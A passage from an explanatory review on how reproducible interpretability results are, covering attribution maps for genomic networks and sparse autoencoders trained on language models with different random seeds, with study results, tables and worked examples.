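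The researchers first compared the copies on held-out parts of the reference genome, the standard human sequence on which they had trained. The predictions of two copies had a median correlation above 0.9 for every type of measurement. Their saliency maps also tended to highlight the same regions as affecting a gene's activity. The researchers made these maps by summing absolute gradients over 128-letter windows, which are too coarse to show whether the maps also matched at individual motifs.

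All five copies sometimes made the same mistake. One test used tracks from CAGE, an experiment that measures where cells begin copying genes into RNA. At gene starts where the experiment had found a peak, all five copies predicted the peak in about 60% of cases, all five missed it in about 20%, and they disagreed in the rest. Their unanimous predictions at these sites were therefore wrong about a quarter of the time.

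The copies' predictions differed much more for genetic variants. The researchers took single-letter variants that earlier studies had linked to higher or lower gene expression, and used each copy to predict the direction of the effect. The five copies gave conflicting predictions for 55% of the variants. All five were right on 29% and wrong on 16%.

If each copy had guessed at random, all five would have agreed on only about 6% of the variants, so the copies had learned something in common. But more than a third of their unanimous answers were wrong.

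A majority vote hardly helped. With CAGE tracks, the vote was slightly more accurate than a single copy in 10 of 13 tissues, but with chromatin accessibility tracks it was more accurate in only 5. If five models were each right 60% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right 68% of the time. Voting cannot produce this gain when every copy is guessing or when they all make the same mistake.

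Bajwa and colleagues then predicted the expression of 3,259 genes in 421 people from their personal DNA sequences. For 67% of the genes, the correlation between predicted and measured expression across these people was positive for some copies and negative for others. As before, averaging the copies did not substantially improve on a single one.

The copies also differed in their "drivers", the few variants that accounted for most of the differences in predicted expression between people. In the 100 genes on which the copies disagreed most, a driver tended to appear in only one copy, while in the 100 on which they disagreed least, all five copies often had the same drivers. A biologist who trained only one copy could therefore single out a variant that would not be a driver in the other four.

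In this case, disagreement between predictions was a useful sign that the explanations would differ too. That may not always be true, since earlier work cited by Ley and colleagues found that differences in predictions don't reliably indicate differences in explanations.

### Stability and correctness measured separately

The height-prediction study by Reynolds and Pan shows that stability and correctness can be only weakly connected. Across ten retrained networks, the standard deviation of a variant's importance was typically between 38% and 46% of its mean, depending on the attribution method. If the networks vary independently, averaging ten of them would reduce this to between 12% and 14%.

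To measure correctness, the researchers used another network and counted how many of its 400 synthetic variants each method ranked among the top 1% of all variants. Every method found all the additive variants, for which each copy a person carries has the same effect. Dominant variants, which have their full effect with one copy, and recessive variants, which need two, were harder to find.

The table shows what happened when the researchers combined DeepLIFT with SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy inputs.

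| Measure | DeepLIFT | DeepLIFT with SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Typical variation between networks | 46% | 43% |
| Dominant variants found | 39% | 99% |
| Recessive variants found | 1% | 24% |

SmoothGrad more than doubled the share of dominant variants that DeepLIFT found but hardly changed the stability score, so an analyst who had only that score would have little reason to use SmoothGrad. Even with SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT missed about three-quarters of the recessive variants.

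### Five attribution methods on the same network

Retraining also cannot reveal errors that come from the choice of attribution method. In the earlier example of an output that stops rising once two inputs sum to 1, DeepLIFT credits both inputs and mutagenesis credits neither. If every retrained network computed this function, each method's maps would agree perfectly across seeds, but the two methods would still disagree.

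Zhou, Huang and Li measured this kind of disagreement in networks that predict where proteins bind to DNA. They used three genomic foundation models: DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3 (NTv3). These large networks first train on DNA in general and then learn a specific task, which here was to recognise sequences bound by CTCF, MAX, SP1, TBP or GATA1.

They applied five methods to each trained model: DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, in-silico mutagenesis, LIME and the categorical Jacobian. LIME fits a simple model to the network's predictions on altered versions of a sequence. The categorical Jacobian measures how changing one position affects the model's predictions at other positions.

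For each pair of methods, the researchers ranked the letters in a sequence by the absolute value of their scores and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The average correlation was below 0.4 for every pair. It was highest for mutagenesis and LIME (0.373) and lowest for integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian (−0.021). The appendix gives results for every combination of model and protein, and the researchers report that no single model or protein caused the low agreement.

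These correlations somewhat overstate the disagreement for motif discovery because they give the order of unimportant background letters as much weight as the order of important ones. The researchers also compared the 20 highest-scoring positions from each method. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients had an average Jaccard index of 0.494, which corresponds to about 13 shared positions out of 20. Two random lists of 20 positions from a 200-letter sequence would share about two.

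Some disagreement is also expected because the methods measure different things. As Nagai and colleagues explain, some measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, while others divide the prediction among the letters. The categorical Jacobian instead measures how positions depend on one another. Two maps can therefore differ and both describe the network accurately. This is a problem when a biologist uses only one and treats it as the explanation.

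All the methods can also fail together. The researchers took the highest-scoring stretch in each map, made it the same length as the protein's motif, and measured how much of it overlapped an experimentally supported binding site. The table gives their results for NTv3.

| Protein | Accuracy of NTv3 | Overlap with the binding site |
|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 95.0% | Median above 0.5 for all five methods |
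| GATA1 | 94.1% | Medians mostly 0.2 to 0.4, but near 0 for the categorical Jacobian |
| MAX | 88.5% | Medians of 0.2 to 0.4 |
| SP1 | 87.2% | Close to 0 in the vast majority of sequences |
| TBP | 85.3% | Close to 0 in the vast majority of sequences |

For SP1 and TBP, every method almost always missed the site, even though NTv3 classified more than 85% of the sequences correctly. The evidence is weaker for the other two models, because the appendix plots their overlap scores without giving the numbers, and the researchers describe near-complete failure only for NTv3. The models also differed in accuracy. DNABERT-2 classified only 58.7% of the MAX sequences correctly, so its maps for that protein would reveal little about binding even if they described the model perfectly.

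The failure on SP1 and TBP may be due to the model rather than the attribution methods. NTv3 could have used the GC-rich shortcut described earlier for SP1, and a similar one for TBP, which binds in regions rich in A and T. A masking test fits this explanation. The researchers hid the highest-scoring letters first and recorded how quickly NTv3's prediction fell as they hid more. For SP1 and TBP, the prediction stayed high for most of the test whichever method ranked the letters, as it would if the evidence were spread across many letters.

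The data may also have led NTv3 to rely on sequence outside the binding site. Only about 5% of all TBP sequences contain an annotated site, compared with 41% for CTCF. If many of the sequences labelled as bound by TBP have no recognisable site, the network has to use other features to identify them.

The study did not average over retrained networks. Averaging might reduce some of the disagreement between methods, such as the part caused by ripples in the gradient. It is less likely to help with SP1 and TBP. If using composition improves predictions on the training data, retrained networks will probably all learn to use it. Their maps could then agree closely and still miss the binding site.

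Few published studies would detect such a failure. Zhou, Huang and Li surveyed 3,575 papers and found that 86% relied on a single method and only 2.81% tested an interpretation in the laboratory. The language model they used for the survey matched a human reader's answers 98% of the time in a check of 100 papers. Their search included research on proteins and matched any abstract that mentioned an "attention mechanism", so the percentages do not apply only to networks that read DNA.

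The researchers recommend using at least three methods of different types and comparing the results with a random baseline. The types should differ because related methods can be wrong in the same way. For example, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both compare the input with a reference, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between either one and mutagenesis.

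## Sparse autoencoders trained on one language model with different seeds

The genomics researchers retrained the networks they wanted to explain. With sparse autoencoders (SAEs), researchers can keep the language model fixed and retrain just the SAE used to interpret it, so any disagreement comes from the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) kept the language model, the training text and the order of the text the same, and changed only the SAE's random starting weights. In their main comparison, two SAEs shared only 42% of their features.

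Some researchers hope that SAEs will eventually list every feature in a model, which might let them check safety properties, such as whether the model will ever lie. Such a check would require a complete list, and if two SAEs trained on the same model list different features, at least one list is incomplete.

### Two SAEs with different starting weights

The main experiments use Pythia 160M, a small language model with 160 million weights. Besides attention heads, each of its layers contains a feedforward network, which processes each token separately. The SAEs reconstruct the output of the sixth feedforward network, which is a list of 768 numbers for each token. They have the form

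x̂ = D · TopK(Ex + e) + d

Here x is the feedforward network's output for one token, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The encoder E has one row for each latent, and Ex + e gives each latent a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2, the scores (0.2, 1.5, 0.9, 0.4) become (0, 1.5, 0.9, 0). The decoder D has one column for each latent. The reconstruction is the sum of the active latents' columns, each multiplied by its latent's score, plus a constant, d. Each latent therefore has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it contributes to the reconstruction.

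Each SAE had 32,768 latents. Training minimised the squared difference between x and x̂ over 8 billion tokens of the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. The decoder vectors started as copies of the encoder vectors, but the two could become different during training.

### Pairing the latents

The latents of an SAE have no natural order. If we swap latents 1 and 2 in both the encoder and the decoder, the SAE still computes the same function. Two SAEs could therefore have identical features in different orders, so researchers have to pair up the latents before comparing them.

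Paulo and Belrose gave each latent in the first SAE exactly one partner in the second, choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Suppose two SAEs have three latents each, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Pairing A1 with B1 uses the highest number in the table but leaves at most 0.4 for the other two pairs, for a total of 1.3. The best of the six possible pairings is A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, which totals 1.85. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for problems such as assigning workers to jobs, finds the best pairing without trying them all, but it is still slow for large SAEs. The researchers reported in an earlier blog post for EleutherAI, the group behind the study, that pairing 131,000 latents took 8 hours and more than 300 gigabytes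 of memory.

The algorithm gives every latent a partner, even when no similar latent is left. A3 and B3 have a similarity of only 0.2, so they probably represent different things. Paulo and Belrose therefore ran the algorithm twice, once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if both runs paired the same two latents, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each run.

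This is far above chance. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity within 0.04 of zero, and the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given one would usually have a similarity of only about 0.15.

A simpler rule compares each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, so several latents can share a partner. Paulo and Belrose found that using this rule hardly changed the share of matched features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) also tried both rules in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, and the two sets of matched features had a Jaccard index of 0.978.

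### A third of latents appear in only one of nine SAEs

The matched pairs fell into a high-similarity group and a low-similarity group. About 13,800 of the 32,768 latents (42%) met the rule. The share was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a feedforward network in Meta's much larger Llama 3 8B.

These percentages are less certain than they look. The earlier blog post reported 53% for what appears to be the same Pythia set-up, and the paper does not explain the change. A ten-point difference between two experiments may therefore mean little.

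Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine, and compared all 36 pairs. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of a match in each SAE, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would have no match. Some latents must therefore be much more likely to recur than others.

Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar split in 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is well above 42%, but their SAEs had half as many latents and were trained on the residual stream, and latents were matched by their decoder vectors alone.

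The share of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that continues to zero, which suggests that some latents would remain unique to one SAE no matter how many seeds were added. But the curve was fitted to at most nine SAEs, so it is weak evidence about what would happen with hundreds.

The most frequently active latents tended to have counterparts in all eight other SAEs, and the rarest tended to have none. But many latents with no counterpart were active more often than some that appeared in every SAE.

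### Size, sparsity and training time

Paulo and Belrose varied the SAEs' settings to see what affected the overlap between seeds.

| Change | Overlap between seeds |
|---|---|
| More latents in total | Lower |
| More latents active at once (larger k) | Lower |
| Longer training | Higher |
| Early layers or the last layer, instead of the middle layers | Lower |

Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs trained with different seeds seem to diverge as they get larger. This is surprising if a model has one fixed set of features, because larger SAEs have room for more of those features and so should have more in common.

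Part of this effect could come from insufficient training. With k and the amount of text fixed, an SAE with four times as many latents activates each one on a quarter as many tokens on average, so each latent has fewer examples to learn from. But increasing k also lowered the overlap, even though it gives each latent more examples, so a shortage of examples cannot be the whole explanation.

Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* shows that judging training by reconstruction alone can be misleading. In SAEs trained on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, when SAEs from different seeds were still no more alike than random lists of directions. Their agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 passes, and the average similarity between nearest neighbours levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times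 the random baseline. In Pythia 410M, SAEs of different sizes all reached between 4.3 and 4.7 times the baseline when Liu trained them for long enough. Some of the divergence that Paulo and Belrose observed in larger SAEs might therefore disappear with more training.

Another possible cause is feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general one's role. For example, a latent for the token "lion" may stop a latent for words beginning with L from responding to that token. If absorption differed between seeds, the latents would not match. Paulo and Belrose doubt that this is the main cause, because longer training increases absorption but made their SAEs more alike. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, although the available test may not suit feedforward networks.

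### Unmatched latents can have clear meanings

Researchers could ignore the unmatched latents if they were noise. To test whether they were, Paulo and Belrose had a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write a short description of a latent from 40 examples of text that activated it. The model then used the description to predict which of 200 new examples would activate the latent. Half of them did. The detection score is the share of correct predictions, and guessing gives 0.5.

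The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the latents scored above 0.8. Latents that appeared in more SAEs scored higher on average, but a substantial share of those that appeared in only one SAE also scored high.

One latent in the first SAE responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the second SAE responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English, and scored only 0.56. The two latents had a similarity of 0.10, so the second SAE had no close counterpart to the first latent, even though that latent is easy to describe. Paulo and Belrose selected this pair for its high score in one SAE and low score in the other, so it doesn't show how common such mismatches are.

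A good description also does not prove that the language model uses the feature. Heap et al. (2026) point out in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that high average scores do not guarantee that an SAE has recovered features that matter to the model's computation. Gerasimov and colleagues note that even SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can produce plausible descriptions. The detection scores therefore show only that many unmatched latents respond to recognisable patterns in text.

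### Why earlier studies found over 90% overlap

Earlier research had suggested that SAEs were much more repeatable. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs of the same size trained on GPT-2 and found a counterpart for 94% of latents. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, also reported that ordinary SAEs learned similar features from different seeds. They showed this in plots and gave no percentage in the text, but Paulo and Belrose cite both studies for an overlap above 90%.

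Both studies used an older type of SAE. Instead of keeping a fixed number of latents, it applies ReLU to the scores and adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the latents' activities)

This is an L1 penalty. It makes most latents inactive on any given token, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them active.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the gap to both the type and the size of the SAE. The evidence for type is stronger because they compared several types on GPT-2 using their own matching rule. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even when similar numbers of latents were active.

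SAE size explains less of the gap. Braun and colleagues started with 46,080 latents, and about 26,000 remained in use, so their SAEs were not clearly smaller than the Pythia ones. The SAEs of Leask and colleagues ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents. Longer training does not explain the gap either, since Leask and colleagues used only 300 million tokens. Their matching rule was looser because it compared only decoder vectors and let several latents share a partner, but allowing shared partners hardly mattered when Paulo and Belrose tested it.

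TopK may be more sensitive to the seed because a small change in scores can change which latents it selects. Suppose k is 1 and two latents score 1.00 and 0.99 on a token. Only the first contributes to the reconstruction, so only the first is updated. If slightly different starting weights reverse the order, the second is updated instead, and the difference can grow as training continues. With ReLU, both would be active and both would be updated. Paulo and Belrose suggest this kind of discontinuity as a possible cause but did not test it separately.

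ReLU SAEs can still disagree across seeds. Braun and colleagues also trained ReLU SAEs with only one requirement, that the model's final predictions stay the same when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's internal activity. These SAEs learned quite different features from different seeds. When training also required the activity in later layers to stay close to the original, the features became similar again. The first requirement allowed many solutions, and the second ruled some of them out, much as the Fourier penalty did for attribution maps.

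More repeatable features are not necessarily more accurate. With any seed, an L1 penalty makes latents less active than they should be, which worsens the reconstruction.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that often fewer than 50% of features remain the same across seeds. This fits the TopK results on Pythia and Llama, but not the results of Leask and colleagues or the 75% that Gerasimov and colleagues found. A single percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the type of SAE, its size, its training time and the matching rule.

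### How much depends on the 0.7 threshold

According to EleutherAI's blog post, the researchers chose a similarity threshold of 0.7 because it excluded over 99% of the latents for which the encoder and decoder matchings disagreed. It also excluded some latents for which the matchings agreed, probably many, since the average similarity of those pairs was only 0.72.

A similarity threshold of 0.7 is not very strict. It allows an angle of about 46 degrees between two latents' directions, at which either latent could reconstruct only about half (0.7²) of the other's squared length. Some features counted as "shared" may therefore differ in important ways.

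In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) show how much the threshold can change the result. They applied the same matching rule to SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, comparing those that had seen 50 million tokens with those that had seen 500 million.

| Type of SAE | Same partner in both matchings | Same partner, with similarity above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
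| BatchTopK | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU | 85% | 47% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that sets the number of active latents for a batch of tokens instead of for each token. The ReLU SAEs look much more repeatable than the TopK SAEs with the threshold, but the two types are almost equal without it. Part of the contrast between ReLU and TopK may therefore come from how closely paired latents align rather than from whether latents have a counterpart.

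These SAEs were trained on different data but may have had the same starting weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the two latents have the same index number, which would almost never happen by chance. SAEs with different seeds might agree less. The developers of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, told Paulo and Belrose that all of its SAEs started from the same seed, so similarities among them may also overstate how repeatable the features are.

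Without a threshold, some unrelated latents would count as shared. Ghosh and colleagues found one pair, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, in which one latent responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions, code and lists. The EleutherAI post reported that even without a threshold, more than 30% of latents differed between two Pythia SAEs with 131,000 latents. The threshold strongly affects the percentage of latents counted as shared, but large TopK SAEs still disagree at any reasonable threshold.

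Leask and colleagues chose their similarity threshold by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time, and measuring the effect on reconstruction. In GPT-2, latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so they carried information it lacked. Latents above 0.7 tended to make reconstruction worse by duplicating information the smaller SAE already had. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, the threshold was about 0.4. A threshold that suits one set of SAEs may therefore be too strict for another.

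### A useful decomposition or a complete list

Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up a model's activity rather than a complete and universal list of the features the model uses. Their data support some parts of this conclusion better than others.

The best-supported conclusion is that a single SAE does not contain every latent that training could produce. About 11,500 of the 32,768 latents in a typical Pythia SAE had no counterpart in the other eight, and some of these unmatched latents had clear descriptions. But an SAE that lacks a latent can still represent the same information with other latents. Leask and colleagues found that a latent for Albert Einstein could be broken down into parts such as scientists, famous people and Germany, so one SAE might have a single Einstein latent where another uses several broader ones.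 To test whether information is missing, researchers could add the unmatched latents to the other SAE and check whether its reconstruction improves, as Leask and colleagues did for SAEs of different sizes. Paulo and Belrose compared only the latents' directions and descriptions.

The evidence that no universal list exists is weaker. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the shape of the training loss, which has many local optima, or solutions that no small change can improve. Different starting weights lead to different optima, but one of them could still be better than the rest. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features if, among other conditions, training finds the best solution and that solution is unique, apart from the order of the latents. When SAEs from different seeds disagree, training may not have found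 the best solution, or there may be more than one.

TopK SAEs can also agree more closely than these did. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) reached an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched latents with a carefully chosen architecture. This figure is not directly comparable with 42%, because an average doesn't determine how many pairs pass the 0.7 threshold. If every pair had a similarity of 0.8, all would pass, but if half had 1.0 and half had 0.6, the average would be the same and only half would pass.

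The paper's detection scores measure only how well short descriptions predict when latents are active. Showing that the decomposition is useful requires different evidence, such as success at predicting or changing the model's behaviour.

Disagreement between seeds matters most for claims that something is absent. If a latent reliably responds to country names in court citations, the model's activity contains information about them, whether or not another SAE has the same latent. But if an auditor searches one SAE for a latent related to lying and finds none, an SAE trained with another seed might still have one.

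## What the unstable features represent and how SAEs can be made more repeatable

If a latent in one SAE has no counterpart in another, the second SAE may have missed some information, or it may represent the same information with different latents. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for evidence of both possibilities in their 96 TopK SAEs for GPT-2.

### Stable and unstable features

The researchers define a feature's stability as the probability that a similar feature appears in an independently trained SAE. Two features count as similar if their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. To estimate stability, they took one SAE and, for each of its features, counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match. A feature with matches in 76 of them has an estimated stability of 0.8.

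A feature counts as stable if its score is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In the main set-up, with 16,384 latents of which 64 are active on each token, about 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. In other set-ups, the unstable share ranged from 0.5% in one layer of Gemma 2 2B to 47% in a large SAE trained on Pythia 160M. As the training text grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

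To find out how much stable and unstable features matter, the researchers removed features from each group and measured the damage. Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one. This more than makes up for the difference, because 400 unstable features are active 0.72 times per token in total and 100 stable ones 0.44 times. Removing the stable features still did far more harm, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions when the reconstruction replaced its original activations. Part of the reason may be that stable features more often reach very high activations.

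Unstable features are also more likely than stable ones to respond to parts of words, and less likely to respond to phrases. In descriptions written by a language model, the word "substring" appeared for 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4.1% of unstable features and 32.0% of stable ones. For example, one unstable feature responded to words beginning with "wr", and one stable feature responded to "no longer" and similar phrases. Given only the description, GPT-5 correctly identified a feature's group in 88 of 100 cases.

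### Two descriptions of the same space

Features can fail to match even when two SAEs represent exactly the same information. In four dimensions, the standard basis consists of (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Dividing the columns of a 4-by-4 Hadamard matrix by 2 gives another basis:

h₁ = ½(1, 1, 1, 1)

h₂ = ½(1, −1, 1, −1)

h₃ = ½(1, 1, −1, −1)

h₄ = ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

Both sets span the whole space, so each can describe any activity the other can. But the cosine similarity between any vector in one set and any vector in the other is 0.5 or −0.5, so no features count as shared at a threshold of 0.7.

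Sparsity can favour one set over the other. The vector (2, 1, 0, 0) needs only two standard directions, but it equals 1.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 1.5h₃ + 0.5h₄, so it needs all four Hadamard directions. An SAE limited to two active latents would reconstruct data like this better with the standard set. The vector (1, 1, 0, 0) favours neither set, because it also equals h₁ + h₃ and so needs two directions in both. If typical data need all four directions in either set, sparsity doesn't favour one, and the starting weights may determine which set the SAE learns.

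Gerasimov and colleagues call this basis ambiguity and found signs of it in GPT-2. In groups of equal size, the unstable features effectively spread over about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and the stable ones over about 620. The main directions of one SAE's unstable features also captured the unstable features of other SAEs almost as well as its own.

That overlap is weaker evidence than it sounds, since 450 random directions would capture about 59% of the squared length of an unrelated vector. A second test is harder to explain by chance. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise one SAE's unstable features from their decoder vectors, and it worked about as well on another SAE. Its F1 score, which combines how many unstable features it finds with how often the features it flags are unstable, was about 0.73 on both. The unstable features of different SAEs therefore tend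 to lie in the same region, even though the individual features differ.

Another way to avoid the ambiguity is to compare what whole autoencoders compute. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) does this for a type of autoencoder whose reconstruction can be compared exactly from its weights, and reports over 99% similarity between seeds. Such a comparison would treat the standard and Hadamard bases as identical, but it would not show what a particular latent means.

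### Twenty features in one plane

To check that basis ambiguity can produce unstable features, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in the same plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The features in the plane had a stability of only about 0.25 and matched the true features poorly, but the subspace they spanned was more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

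Rotation within the plane probably doesn't explain all of this. The 0.7 threshold allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, so a latent placed at random in the plane would match a given one about a quarter of the time. If an SAE had five such latents, at least one would match about 77% of the time. A stability of 0.25 therefore suggests that very few of the SAEs' latents lay in the plane, or that the latents also pointed partly out of it. The researchers say that the model shows one possible mechanism but doesn't prove that this mechanism produces every unstable feature in a real language model.

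### How much agreement to expect by chance

Each latent is compared with thousands of others and only its best match counts, so even random sets of directions have an average similarity above zero. This chance level rises with the number of latents and falls with the number of dimensions. Liu derived a formula for it from the expected maximum similarity among random vectors, and the results were within 0.03% of measured baselines in 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

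*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, shows why this baseline matters. With limited computing power, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between decoder vectors was still within 1.5% of chance (at most about 0.152 for a baseline of 0.150). Longer training raised this similarity, but agreement between SAEs on when latents were active and what they did increased more slowly. The paper recommends reporting all these measures alongside reconstruction.

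Dividing a score by its baseline, as Liu does, can also mislead. The baseline for the modular-arithmetic model was about 0.30, so even perfect agreement would have been only 3.3 times the baseline. The higher ratios in Pythia 410M, where the baseline is lower, do not necessarily mean closer agreement. Reporting how much of the distance from chance to 1 a score covers may be clearer. For the modular-arithmetic model's final similarity, this is (0.73 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 61%.

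Scores well above chance can still be artefacts of the training procedure. When Liu reset inactive latents during training, similarity jumped to 0.888 after ten passes through the data, then fell below that of SAEs trained without resets. Stopping at the tenth pass would have given a misleadingly high score.

### A standard measure of consistency

Song and colleagues want researchers to report agreement between seeds as routinely as they report reconstruction. They propose the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which uses the one-to-one pairing described earlier and averages the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs:

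PW-MCC = (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)|

Here n is the number of latents, and bᵢ is the partner of aᵢ. The measure needs no threshold, but it is sensitive to basis ambiguity. The standard and Hadamard bases score 0.5, which is lower than two random sets of four directions usually score.

The researchers also give a theoretical reason to expect TopK SAEs to agree. Suppose that no two sparse combinations of an SAE's latents produce the same output. Two such SAEs that perfectly reconstruct a sufficiently varied dataset must then have the same latents, apart from their order and scale. The theorem guarantees this for a particular set of examples, which grows very quickly with the size of the SAE. With 16 latents, three active at a time, the set has 940,800 examples. Real SAEs have thousands of latents and reconstruct their data imperfectly, so the theorem shows only that agreement is possible.

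In a test with 16 known features in eight dimensions, TopK SAEs had a similarity of 0.97 to the true features, and ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had 0.63. Two random sets of features of this size would score roughly 0.6, so the ReLU result may be little better than chance.

TopK SAEs trained on Pythia 160M reached the PW-MCC of about 0.80 mentioned earlier, against a chance level of roughly 0.15. This is close to a best case, because Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest agreement. Similarity also varied widely with how often a latent was active. It averaged 0.51 for latents active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for the most active ones, so the researchers ask for scores broken down by frequency.

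Song and colleagues ranked SAE types differently from Gerasimov and colleagues, who found ReLU SAEs the most stable. One likely reason is that PW-MCC averages over every latent, and many latents in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs were rarely active and matched poorly.

Song and colleagues accept that a decomposition can be useful for exploratory work without being repeatable, but argue that claims about causes or safety need a measured level of stability. They also argue that any circuit built from features that change between runs is hard to verify.

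### An SAE designed to give one answer

SAEs with matching dictionaries (lists of decoder vectors) can still use them differently, so comparing dictionaries is not enough. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines an SAE as nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give almost the same dictionary and almost the same latent activity for each input, apart from the order and sign of the latents.

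They prove that two SAEs can have the same dictionary and reconstruct an input perfectly without using the same latents. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), ignoring their lengths, and two latents can be active at once. The point (3, 3) is 3 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1), but it is also 2 × (1, 0.5) + 2 × (0.5, 1), so one SAE could use the first two latents and the other SAE the last two.

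The researchers rule out such cases with a condition on the dictionary D:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Here z lists the latents' activities, and a small δ means that directions used together are nearly perpendicular. Checking every possible combination of latents would take too long, so the condition covers only the combinations that occur for pairs of real inputs. If two SAEs meet this condition, reconstruct almost every input well, and have enough variety in which latents are active and how strongly, their dictionaries and activities must be nearly the same. The difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. While checking the proof with the program Lean, the researchers found that their original assumption about variety was too weak and replaced it.

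The condition also shows why the 20 features in one plane are difficult. At most two directions in a plane can be perpendicular, so the theorem gives no guarantee when several of those features can occur together.

Nelson and colleagues make three changes to the TopK SAE. First, they allow latents to have negative activity and keep the k latents with the largest absolute activity, so one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. Second, they add a training penalty for breaking the perpendicularity condition. Third, they replace the single-step encoder with one that revises the latents' scores over five steps. The table shows the results as these changes are added one at a time. "Overlap" is the Jaccard index between the sets of latents that two SAEs activate on the same input, after the SAEs' latents have been paired.

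| SAE | Synthetic data: dictionary similarity | Synthetic data: overlap | Pythia 160M: dictionary similarity | Pythia 160M: overlap | Pythia 160M: reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| With negative activity | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

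On synthetic data, the full version is almost perfectly repeatable. On Pythia, the largest gain comes from allowing negative activity, which raises the overlap from about 23 shared latents to about 31 when 40 are active at a time. Adding the penalty then lowers the overlap, and adding the five-step encoder brings it below that of the ordinary TopK SAE, although it also gives the best reconstruction. The full version does beat TopK on the size of the difference between the two SAEs' activities, which falls from 0.492 to 0.297.

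In DINOv2, an image model, the penalty gave the highest overlap of the four versions (0.585, against 0.519 for TopK), but the five-step encoder again reduced overlap. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training on real activity fails to find the best solution. Their theorem also guarantees close agreement only when reconstruction is nearly perfect, and none of the SAEs trained on real models came close to that.

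### Changing the type of SAE or pooling several runs

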